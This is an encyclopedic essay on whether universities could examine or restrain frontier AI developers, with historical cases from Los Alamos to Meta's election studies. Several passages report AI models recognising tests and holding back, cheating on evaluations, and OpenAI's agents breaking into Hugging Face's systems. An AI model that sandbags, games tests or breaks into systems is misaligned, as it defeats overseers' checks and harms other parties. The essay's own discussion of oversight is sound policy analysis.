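# Universities as overseers of advanced AI development

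## What it would mean for a university to oversee an AI developer

University oversight of artificial intelligence is the idea that universities could examine, counterbalance or even restrain the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers. The best known is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Frontier developers build general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can then write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The idea appeals to its supporters because universities employ many people who understand these systems but do not sell the systems themselves. It has no standard form, and its supporters range from people who want more public money for academic research to people who want a body that could keep a model off the market.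 "Oversight" here means any outside examination of a developer's models or conduct, whether or not the examiner can make the developer change course.

Frontier developers build and release models in a fairly regular sequence. Managers decide how large a model to build and secure the computing power. Engineers gather data and train the model by adjusting billions of numerical values (the weights) until it performs well, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Staff test the result, often while colleagues already use it for the company's own work. Executives decide whether to release it, to whom and with which safeguards, and engineers keep changing it afterwards.

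An outsider could examine a developer's work at several points. Training leaves records of data, computing power and safety decisions. Internal use matters because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Testing before release is the most familiar point for outside scrutiny. After an incident, investigators can read the logs and work out what went wrong. The same paper surveyed practice at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The tests were one-off and focused on models, with much less attention to how a company governs itself.

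### Four roles

A university that competes with AI developers or criticises them through its own research, but has no formal part in their decisions, acts as a counterweight. For example, a medical school might publish a study of the bad advice a popular chatbot gives to patients, and the company could then fix the fault or ignore the study. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in Times Higher Education's *Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI* that corporations alone decide how people will apply AI, and that independent experts can challenge them in a way that people with a commercial stake cannot. *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford policy brief, recommends that governments keep investing in public-sector AI and reports that companies have over 1,000 times more computing power than universities.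 That argument concerns research capacity, and more funding would not necessarily give a university access to a developer's internal work.

An independent evaluator tests a model or reviews a developer's safety claims. For example, a university's biosecurity laboratory might receive a model some weeks before release, test whether it would help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen, and publish the findings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluation, pointed out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that academics can do such work without belonging to an evaluation organisation. How much oversight this provides depends on who chooses the questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety, which makes the company's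 own claims the starting point. Brundage and colleagues wanted outsiders to set their own measures and criteria as well.

A government might also pay a university to house and staff an AI safety institute, a publicly backed organisation that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The university would pay the salaries and lend its scientific standing, under a mandate from the state. The United States already has a suitable form for this, the federally funded research and development centre, which is a laboratory that the government funds and that a university, non-profit or company runs under rules on independence.

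A gatekeeper has the most power, because it can stop a model's training or release by refusing approval. For example, a law could bar developers from releasing any model above a certain level of capability until a university panel approves it.

One university could hold several of these roles, but they can conflict. Evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access, and companies may stop inviting a department to test unreleased models if it acts as a counterweight by publishing harsh criticism.

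### What an evaluation can show

Whatever its role, a university that oversees a developer would spend much of its time on model evaluations. In an evaluation, as NPR described it, researchers give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a system can do. To test whether a model can hack, for example, an evaluator might give it some break-in exercises and count how many it completes. If the model does well, the developer may make it decline such requests from the general public. Other evaluations look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and some examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model. Developers then fix what they can and test again before deciding whether to release the model.

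What the evaluator tests also matters. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, observed that much research tests the bare model, whereas people use applications built on it. Broader systems are harder to measure. Reuel told NPR that each step from model to system to several agents acting together adds sources of variation, and that researchers have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

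The main limit of a test is that its result may not hold elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. All tests have this weakness to some degree, but AI models also increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe that nobody is watching. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation non-profit METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models have also begun to cheat more on tests.

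A test result that suggests a model is dangerous is therefore stronger evidence than one that suggests it is safe. If a model breaks into a practice network, the evaluator has shown that it can. If it fails, the model may lack the skill, the evaluator may have prompted it badly, or the model may have recognised the exercise and held back.

Evaluation is still worth doing. Mallen thought that researchers now have "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and Brundage and colleagues recorded that British and American government testers had found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then addressed. Unclear results cause the most difficulty for a gatekeeper, which would need a rule for whether to release a model unless tests show danger or hold it back until tests show safety. No current evaluation can show that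 a model is safe, so the stricter rule, read literally, would stop nearly every release. The looser rule would let through any model that hides its abilities well enough.

### Five tests for an overseer

Five tests help to decide whether a university, or any other body, could do the job.

| Test | Deciding question |
|---|---|
| Independence | Who pays the overseer, and who appoints its people? |
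| Access | What may the overseer see? |
| Competence | Who on its staff can judge what they see? |
| Capacity | How fast can it work, and with how many people? |
| Authority | What happens if its answer is no? |

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer, said that, at a minimum, the developer should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, listed subtler ties, including reliance on regular contracts from a single company, shares in it, and later jobs there. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many of the forum's twelve member research organisations grew with funding from effective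 altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with existential risk, and that the same people recur on their boards. On his account, an evaluator could meet the letter's conditions on company money and still depend on a small group of donors.

Universities usually have more varied funding than a small non-profit, but the history of financial auditing gives reason to doubt that they would be neutral towards companies that fund them. Arthur Andersen was a respected auditor, yet Koivula and Tlaie recalled that it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while it was supposed to be auditing Enron's books, and looked away from signs of fraud. Some people still treat universities' neutrality as given. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part 3* claimed that companies can fund long-term studies of AI systems while the university role "supplies the neutral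 oversight" that makes the findings credible.

How much access an overseer needs depends on what it wants to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's access to the target model's internals, the number of queries it could make and its size.

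- To estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger probe helped more than a deeper view.
- To catch a developer who reported the model's answer to a different input, the deeper view was decisive.
- To spot lies by four large language models, the first hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the model's calculation) that the probe could read made the crucial difference. More queries and larger probes helped modestly.

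These results suggest that when a company refuses an overseer deep access to its model, the overseer can sometimes, but not always, compensate with more queries and computing power. The results are not a basis for exact quotas, because the classifiers were far simpler than a frontier model and a better audit method might achieve more with the same resources.

Access also raises legal questions. At an October 2024 workshop that researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped to convene, participants called for safe harbours, which are promises that people who test a model in good faith will not be sued or lose their accounts, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Overseers also need to check whether companies do what they promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee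 level" access, but the pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Overseers with the expertise to judge AI developers tend to be less independent of them. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies. METR, for instance, has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. A computer science department whose graduates go to work for developers is likely to have the same problem.

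Short access periods limit what outside testers can do. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed to five business days of testing OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four. A voluntary standard in the field says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. According to Axios, testers also often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they hit before they can run anything large. Slow academic publishing adds to the time problem. Brundage and colleagues warned that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its system. A study that spends a year in peer review may therefore describe a model that nobody uses any more.

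The remaining question is how much authority the overseer has. If an overseer says no, the result may be nothing, an embarrassing publication, a delay or a legal ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change this. Without such a mandate, an overseer's main power is the right to publish, and even that can be weak. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the outside investigators worked through seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, as Goyal and colleagues noted.

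### The university and the professor

People often speak of academia overseeing AI when they mean individual academics. Zico Kolter, for example, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Accounts of the committee's power differ. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* said that it makes recommendations. OpenAI then announced that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that the committee could halt a release, but in the same article Kolter spoke of being able to "request delays". *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026),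 a Ukrainian report that drew on TechCrunch, said that the committee had the final decision.

By any of the later accounts, Kolter, a professor, has something close to a gatekeeper's power. He also has good access, since an agreement with California's attorney general allows him to attend every meeting of OpenAI's for-profit board. The arrangement is weakest on independence, because Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit that formally controls the company, and the three other panel members O'Brien counted in November 2025 were also OpenAI directors.

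Carnegie Mellon publicised the appointment, but the seat belongs to Kolter, not the university. If the committee cleared a dangerous model, the public could hold him, his fellow directors and OpenAI responsible, but would have little basis for blaming his employer. The role is also not subject to academic norms of openness. Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety panel, declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Сизов reported that by September 2026 Kolter had not commented publicly on that year's incidents. Goyal and Cen, who wrote about the narrow terms of the Hugging Face inquiry and drew attention to the limits OpenAI placed on outsiders, also work at Carnegie Mellon, and like Kolter they do not speak for the university.

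Signing a public statement does not commit the signatory's university either. For example, more than 100 experts signed a letter calling for independent oversight in September 2026 (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). *Frontier AI Auditing* lists authors from Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and Yale, but notes that authorship does not imply endorsement by their organisations.

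A university's conflicts of interest also affect more people than a professor's. A professor who consults for a developer can disclose the fee, stay out of certain studies or stop consulting. If a university signs a large contract with the developer or holds its shares, the conflict affects all its employees, including a researcher who has never dealt with the company and wants to publish something unwelcome about it. For a university to oversee a developer in its own name, its governing body would have to accept the task, appoint and replace the reviewers, protect them when the company objects, and answer for their mistakes.

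## Earlier technologies that universities ran or checked, 1943 to 2023

In 1943 the Regents, who govern the University of California, agreed to run the secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bomb. In later decades universities reviewed the safety of genetic engineering, passed reports of software flaws to rival companies and studied Facebook with the company's help. None of these arrangements gave a university control over a private industry, but in each the university had some but not all of what an overseer needs.

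### The University of California's weapons laboratories

The Regents knew little about the laboratory they had agreed to run. The university's president, Robert Gordon Sproul, speculated in public that it might be working on a death ray, according to Pelfrey's *History's Coils* (2018). Sproul wanted the university to leave weapons work when the war ended, but the Army and the physicist Ernest Lawrence persuaded him to continue. In 1952 the university opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, east of Berkeley, so that the two would compete. By 1990 each laboratory had about 8,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion a year, three-quarters of it for military work, the Los Angeles Times reported (1990). The university's net fee was about $7 million a year.

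The federal government set the laboratories' priorities and paid for their programmes. The university employed the staff and monitored the quality of the science through peer review. Its officials regarded this as a public service, and for about three decades the two sides settled most disputes by discussion. The Department of Energy, which took over the laboratories in the 1970s, could not dismiss the university's employees, which gave them some protection. After a security scandal in 1999, the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, demanded on camera that the director of Los Alamos fire several people. The director refused, and the university later imposed milder penalties.

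The university had no comparable power over the weapons. Two of its presidents, David Saxon and David Gardner, argued that the US president and Congress should decide whether the country needed nuclear weapons. The university's role was to protect the scientists' independence and ensure the government received unbiased advice. It could decline to renew its contract, but the government could then have hired another manager. Academic management was therefore meant only to check the quality and honesty of the science, and critics questioned whether it did so.

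The first major faculty review, by a committee under the political scientist Paul Zinner, called the university a "benevolent absentee landlord". (Pelfrey dates the report to 1970, while a later faculty committee gives 1969.) All but one of Zinner's colleagues accepted the connection with weapons work in principle, but they objected that the Regents' role was largely ornamental and that the university followed government policy without raising the objections an academic institution should. In 1978 another committee proposed that the Regents set up a board of overseers for the laboratories. The university president's office supported the idea but gave it up when the Department of Energy opposed it, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy on the University's Relations* (1996).

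That 1996 report contains the most detailed case against the university's management. Its authors, a committee of professors, concluded that the university "does not actually manage the Laboratories". It did not shape their scientific goals or control their programme budgets, and it left the laboratory directors to negotiate both with the Department of Energy. The committee also found that:

- the university had hired its chief laboratory overseers from the laboratories, to which they returned afterwards, along with 30 to 35 other staff;
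- the department paid the legal costs when employees sued, so neither the university nor the laboratory managers had a financial reason to treat staff better;
- the university had done little to protect internal critics.

The last finding is directly relevant to the promise of unbiased advice. Roy Woodruff, a senior Livermore scientist, lost his position after he criticised the physicist Edward Teller's claims during the debate over the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Another scientist, Hugh DeWitt, lost his security clearance over a review article, although everything in it had already appeared in the Congressional Record. When state legislators pressed the university to do more, it planned to appoint three current or former laboratory employees to look out for flawed or distorted research, as The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported.

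In 1990, 64.4% of the 4,791 professors who voted favoured phasing out the contracts, on a turnout of 45%. The faculty's representative reported the result to the Regents as 28% for, 15% against and 57% "other", a category that included everyone who had not voted, and the Regents renewed the contracts.

Faculty opinion later changed. In April 1996 the Academic Council, the leadership body of the University of California Academic Senate, decided that the university's management should be modified but not ended, according to the Senate's *UC Should Retain Management Of DOE Labs, Council Says* (1996). Professors backed the university's role by 61% to 39% that year and by three to one in 2004. Supporters in 2004 cited the research opportunities, the quality of the unclassified science and national service, none of which shows that the university was checking what the laboratory did. The critics'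 account of who decided what is hard to dismiss as partisan, because Pelfrey, who is much more sympathetic to the university, describes the same division of work.

#### How the sole contract ended

The university lost its sole control over security and bookkeeping. In 1998 the director of Los Alamos knew that the FBI suspected a spy in the division that designed nuclear weapons, but the FBI forbade him to tell the university's president, Richard Atkinson. Atkinson learned of the case about a day before the *New York Times* reported in March 1999 that the laboratory had dismissed the suspect, Wen Ho Lee. The prosecution later collapsed, and Lee pleaded guilty only to one count of downloading classified information. The judge said the government had embarrassed the nation. By then a presidential advisory board had criticised both the laboratories and the Department of Energy for lax security.

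In 2000 two computer drives with classified information disappeared from Los Alamos for some weeks and were found behind a copying machine. In 2002 the laboratory's managers fired two employees who had reported irregular purchases to the department, and a university review team found more than 250 audit recommendations that nobody had acted on. Auditors reviewed 170,000 transactions and found only $3,000 of fraud and $320,000 of costs that the contract might not allow. Even so, James Greenwood, a congressman investigating the laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the university would have to answer for its accounting as well as its weapons work.

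Patel (2012) told a Senate committee that the department decided in April 2003 to open the Los Alamos contract to competition, and that Congress required competition for the long-standing contracts in 2004. On December 21, 2005, the government awarded the Los Alamos contract to a company whose members included the university and the engineering firm Bechtel. Bechtel would handle daily management and the university would run the science, under a seven-year contract worth up to $548 million, according to Physics Today's *LANL has new boss* (2006). A similar team, this time led by Bechtel, won the Livermore contract in 2007. The university kept a share of the Los Alamos contract in 2018, when it passed to a team that also included Texas A&M University and the non-profit Battelle, according to Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract*.

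Of the five tests, the university did best on competence. It had formal access to everything, but the Lee case showed that the government could withhold what mattered most. Its capacity was tiny for most of the period. Before the 1992 contracts, one scientist-manager and a secretary handled laboratory administration in the president's office; afterwards, more than 20 people did. The university depended on the government for the contract and on the laboratories for its overseers. It had authority over staff and scientific standards, but never over whether a weapon should exist.

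### What the rules for federal research centres require

Los Alamos and Livermore are both federally funded research and development centres. The US government's current purchasing rules, *FAR Overhaul*, require such a centre to "operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence", stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the agency that sponsors it. An organisational conflict arises when a body's other business could bias its judgement or give it an unfair advantage.

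In return, the centre receives unusual access, including to sensitive and proprietary data belonging to the government or its suppliers. It may not use this access to compete with private companies. A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and before renewing it the agency must review whether it still needs the centre and whether the centre has remained objective. The agency must also have enough expertise of its own to judge the work. An older version of these rules, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, imposes largely the same duties. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* has required the department's contracting officers to use the new text since February 1, 2026.

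These rules address part of the independence problem. A university running such a centre to test AI models could not let it sell a rival model, and would have a recognised way to handle company secrets. But the rules mainly protect the government from a contractor's private interests, and do little to limit the government's influence over the contractor, since the government funds and reviews the centre and decides whether it continues. They also give the centre no right to inspect a company that does not supply the government, and no power to stop what it examines.

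### Biosafety committees after Asilomar

In the 1970s, biologists gave universities real power to refuse experiments. Researchers had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these into guidelines in June 1976. For each type of experiment, the guidelines set a level of physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and of biological containment, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

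Each university that did this research had to set up an institutional biosafety committee. Scientists submit their plans to the committee, which assesses the risks and the proposed containment and can ask for stronger precautions or reject the plan. Many types of experiment cannot start until the committee approves them, and the riskiest also need NIH's approval. NIH can withdraw funding from an institution that ignores the rules.

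The independence of these committees is much less clear. NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) sets a minimum of five members, at least two of them unaffiliated with the institution, so insiders can hold three of the five seats on the smallest committees. NIH's *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape* (2001) described the typical early committee as made up of university or medical school employees, mostly faculty and officials. Such members know the science and can visit nearby laboratories, but they also share departments, grants and reputations with the scientists whose work they review.

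The Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of biosafety committees for their minutes. In *Mandate for Failure* (2004), it reported that many committees rarely met or could not produce meaningful records. The group was a critic rather than a neutral auditor, but committees that rarely meet cannot review much research. NIH now requires institutions to publish the approved minutes of every meeting held from June 1, 2025, with permitted redactions, and NIH publishes members' names, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

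The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed one of the strongest early checks in July 1976, when it halted the riskier kinds of DNA research at Harvard and MIT while a board of local residents studied the question. The board heard from scientists on both sides and recommended in early 1977 that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. Its members were not experts in the field, but they had no stake in the research, and the council that appointed them could enforce a refusal.

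The original guidelines bound researchers through NIH's money, so companies that paid for their own experiments could choose whether to follow them. This gap in the committees' jurisdiction matters for any comparison with AI. NIH is now changing the rules again, and published a draft replacement on August 19, 2026 that is open for comment until October 19, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The draft would cover all biohazards, ease the rules for low-risk research and strengthen the committees, according to NIH's *Request for Comment*. NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in the autumn.

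Biosafety committees score well on access, competence and authority but are weakest on independence. Their capacity depends on how much each university is willing to spend. A frontier AI developer could copy this arrangement by setting up an internal committee with two outside members, which would have the same strengths and weakness.

### The CERT Coordination Center

In 1988 Carnegie Mellon University became an intermediary between companies that did not trust one another. On November 2 that year Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It disabled perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those connected. System administrators struggled to share fixes because they had no agreed point of contact. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, asked the university's Software Engineering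 Institute, a federally funded research and development centre, to provide one. The institute set up what became the CERT Coordination Center.

The centre soon began handling software flaws as well as emergencies. Anyone who finds a flaw can report it to the centre in confidence. Its analysts check the report, work out which companies' products share the flaw and contact each company privately. After the companies prepare fixes, the centre publishes a description of the flaw and a list of affected products. A university-based centre suits this work because a software company would hesitate to give a competitor the details of a flaw it has not yet fixed.

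The centre's main power is to choose when to publish a flaw. It cannot order a company to repair a product or take it off sale. In its early years it tended to wait for companies to repair flaws before publishing, and frustrated researchers began to post flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. In 2000 the centre adopted a policy of normally publishing 45 days after the first report, whether or not the companies had a repair ready. If a company ignored the centre, customers and attackers would still learn of the flaw.

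This authority is modest, but it requires neither a statute nor the company's consent. It is limited because the centre learns of a flaw only if somebody reports it, and large companies can coordinate a response among themselves. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors in 2017, Intel and other companies prepared their response privately for months. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's response team, before the news became public.

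Two episodes also raised doubts about the centre's neutrality. In 2001 the centre and an industry association formed the Internet Security Alliance, whose paying members could receive warnings before the public did. Critics objected that a publicly funded centre should not sell early warnings. In 2014 researchers at the Software Engineering Institute found a way to identify users of Tor, a network that hides people's identities online, and withdrew a planned conference talk about it. A federal judge wrote in 2016 that the Defense Department, the centre's sponsor, had funded the research and that the government had obtained a suspect's internet address from the institute by subpoena. Carnegie Mellon had said earlier that it complied with lawful subpoenas and received no payment for doing so. Tor users had still learned that information about a flaw could reach the police from a university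 known for helping to fix flaws.

The centre was competent and usually fast enough for its job. It was independent enough of software companies for rivals to use it, but much less independent of the state. Its practice of publishing flaws after a fixed deadline may be easier to copy for AI than a biosafety committee's veto. However, some flaws in AI models can't be fixed quickly, and publishing them could mostly help attackers.

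### Social Science One

By 2018 academics wanted to study companies that held far more data on social behaviour than any university. Facebook had good reason to be wary of sharing its data, because in March that year newspapers reported that a Cambridge University researcher had collected data on tens of millions of its users through a personality quiz and passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The following month Facebook announced that two professors, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, would lead an organisation to give researchers data on social media and elections. The organisation, later named Social Science One, was meant to protect both users' privacy and academic freedom.

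King and Persily explained the design in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*. A company that shows outsiders its internal data wants to approve what they publish, but an academic who needs that approval is not independent. To address this conflict of interest, King and Persily proposed splitting the task between two groups.

1. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements and learn what data the company held. They would choose topics and datasets, and give up the right to publish research based on what they saw.
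2. Other academics would apply to use the chosen data. They would see only those data, but the company could not review or block their findings.

Charitable foundations, rather than Facebook, would pay for the research, and the Social Science Research Council, an independent non-profit, would organise peer review of the applications. If Facebook failed to cooperate, the commission could say so publicly. On paper, this was an ingenious way to reconcile access with independence, because nobody needed to have both at once.

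The design did not make Facebook deliver the data. The organisers had announced an enormous dataset of web links shared on Facebook, and the council chose the first research teams in April 2019. Facebook's lawyers and engineers worried about European privacy law and that someone could identify individual users. In August the foundations gave the company until September 30 to provide the full data. Facebook missed the deadline, and the foundations began to wind down their support. In December the project's academic leaders publicly called the situation untenable.

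Facebook released the dataset in February 2020, nearly two years after the announcement. It covered about 38 million links that users had each shared publicly more than 100 times. To protect users, Facebook added random noise to the counts under a variant of differential privacy. In the standard version of this method, two datasets *D* and *D′* differ only in one person's data, and a randomised procedure *M* must satisfy

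P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

for every possible set of results *S*. When ε is small, the results look almost the same whether or not a given person is in the data, so an outsider can learn little about that person. Smaller values of ε require more noise. Large totals survive this well, but small groups and rarely shared links become difficult to study. Facebook said that it had spent more than $11 million and assigned more than 20 full-time staff to the project, so the delay was not simply a refusal to cooperate.

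The dataset also had a much worse fault, which, unlike the noise, was unintended and undocumented. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left about half of its US users out of the dataset. These were the users whose political leanings its systems could not infer. By then researchers had spent more than a year on analyses that, for the United States, described only politically engaged users. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed the problem, but only because Facebook happened to have published a report that he could compare with the data.

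Social Science One had strong academic leaders, money from outside the company and a fair procedure for choosing researchers, but it depended on Facebook's engineers for access and capacity. Its only power was to complain publicly. The foundations and the academics both did so, and Facebook responded by releasing data late and in a form that nobody outside the company could verify.

### The Meta 2020 election studies

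In the next collaboration, academics worked more closely with the company. In 2020 Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) invited Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead a study of its effects on that year's US presidential election. Both had chaired committees at Social Science One. They recruited 15 other academics, who worked with Meta's researchers.

The academics took no payment from Meta, although Meta covered the cost of the research. They registered their hypotheses and methods before seeing the results, which made it difficult to drop an inconvenient finding later. The lead academic authors had the final say over each paper's content, and Meta could ask for changes only for legal or privacy reasons. But only Meta's staff could work with the raw data, so they ran the analyses that the academics had planned.

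The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, and a further one followed in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. Their main results were:

| Study | What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Feed order | Gave a random group a chronological feed for three months, in samples of about 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users | People spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, with no significant change in polarisation |
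| Like-minded sources | Cut such content from about 54% to 36% of what a group of users saw, in a sample of about 23,000 | No measurable effect on eight attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims |
| Exposure to news | Analysed political news for 208 million US users | Strong ideological separation; 97% of the links that fact-checkers rated false had mostly conservative audiences |
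| Deactivation | Paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election, in samples of about 20,000 and 16,000 | Little or no effect on polarisation |

No outsider could have run these experiments without Meta, and some of the findings were unwelcome to the company. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, nevertheless presented the first papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. The experiments cannot support a claim that broad, because they changed some people's feeds for only a few months during one election, in a country where people had already used social media for more than a decade.

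Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's outside observer and published his assessment in *Science* as *Independence by Permission* (2023). He found the research rigorous and ethical, and he did not accuse Meta of suppressing results, but he concluded that the project should not serve as a model. Meta had shaped the agenda and the workflow, and its researchers knew what data the company held and how it had organised them. The academics had to request data without knowing everything they might have asked for.

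The academics' defence rested on the terms they had negotiated. Meta could not veto a paper over its findings, the analysis plans were on record, and the restrictions on raw data protected users who had not agreed to share their information with outside researchers. This is a good defence against the charge that Meta controlled the conclusions, but it does not fully address Wagner's main complaint, about which questions the academics could know to ask.

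The same difficulty arose in a dispute in 2024, when Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that, during the feed experiment, Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The ordinary algorithmic feed was therefore more restrictive than usual, and readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm limits misinformation. The academics replied that they had compared the two feeds as they existed during the study and had warned that results could differ at other times. Both points can be true. The company could change the feed during the study, and a frontier developer could create the same problem by updating its model during an outside evaluation.

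On the five tests, the project clearly improved on Social Science One in access and capacity, because Meta's engineers did much of the work. The academics were fully competent. They had authority over their own papers but not over Meta's products, and Meta could decline to repeat the exercise. Researchers whom a company has not invited are in an even weaker position. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with the help of volunteers, saying they had broken its rules on data collection. Pressure can also come from politicians, as it did before Stanford wound down its Internet Observatory, a centre for research on online abuse, in 2024.

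### A legal right to data in the European Union

The European Union has tried to give researchers a legal right to request platform data, so that access doesn't depend on the company's permission. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, lets researchers apply for internal data from platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. They can use the data to study systemic risks, such as effects on elections, public health or children, and to assess what the companies do about them.

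An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that the data will be secure. The applicant must also need the data for the stated purpose and promise to publish the results free of charge. A national regulator, usually in the country where the company has its EU headquarters, checks these conditions and sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for an amendment, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides whether to grant the amendment.

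The Digital Services Act changes who can refuse researchers access to data. Facebook risked only a loss of goodwill if it missed a deadline under Social Science One, whereas a company that breaks its obligations under the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The regulator also now judges whether a researcher is independent, which the companies used to do.

Researchers could not use this right until October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules for internal data, which the Commission had adopted that July, took effect. 2026 is the first full year in which they can apply. The first enforcement came under a separate part of Article 40, which covers data that anyone can see on a platform and came into use earlier. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for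 several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access.

Researchers still have to know what to ask for, which was Wagner's objection to the Meta studies. To help with this, the detailed rules require companies to publish an overview of the data they hold, but the companies write the overviews themselves. Article 40 also covers only designated online services, not AI developers as such. It can help a university study a chatbot's effects if the chatbot is part of a designated service, but it gives nobody the right to examine a new model before its release.

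## Computing power, money and political pressure, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained a program called AlexNet to recognise objects in photographs. He used two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once and that shops sold for gaming computers. AlexNet won that year's main image-recognition contest, and its success led much of the field to adopt neural networks. Within months Krizhevsky and his collaborators, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had joined Google.

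Universities could not match what Google and its rivals came to spend on chips and salaries, so they have no frontier models to sell. This is part of their appeal as overseers, but being outspent also left them short of the computers and staff that an overseer needs. Their research depends on money from governments and, increasingly, from AI companies.

### How companies took the lead

Until 2014 universities produced more notable machine learning models each year than companies did, according to Klyman and colleagues. In 2023 companies produced 51 and universities 15. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 87 notable models from industry in 2025, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two and two from elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group, compiles these figures by hand and chooses models for their technical advances, historical importance or citations. The figures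 therefore don't cover every model, but the trend is too large for the selection method to explain.

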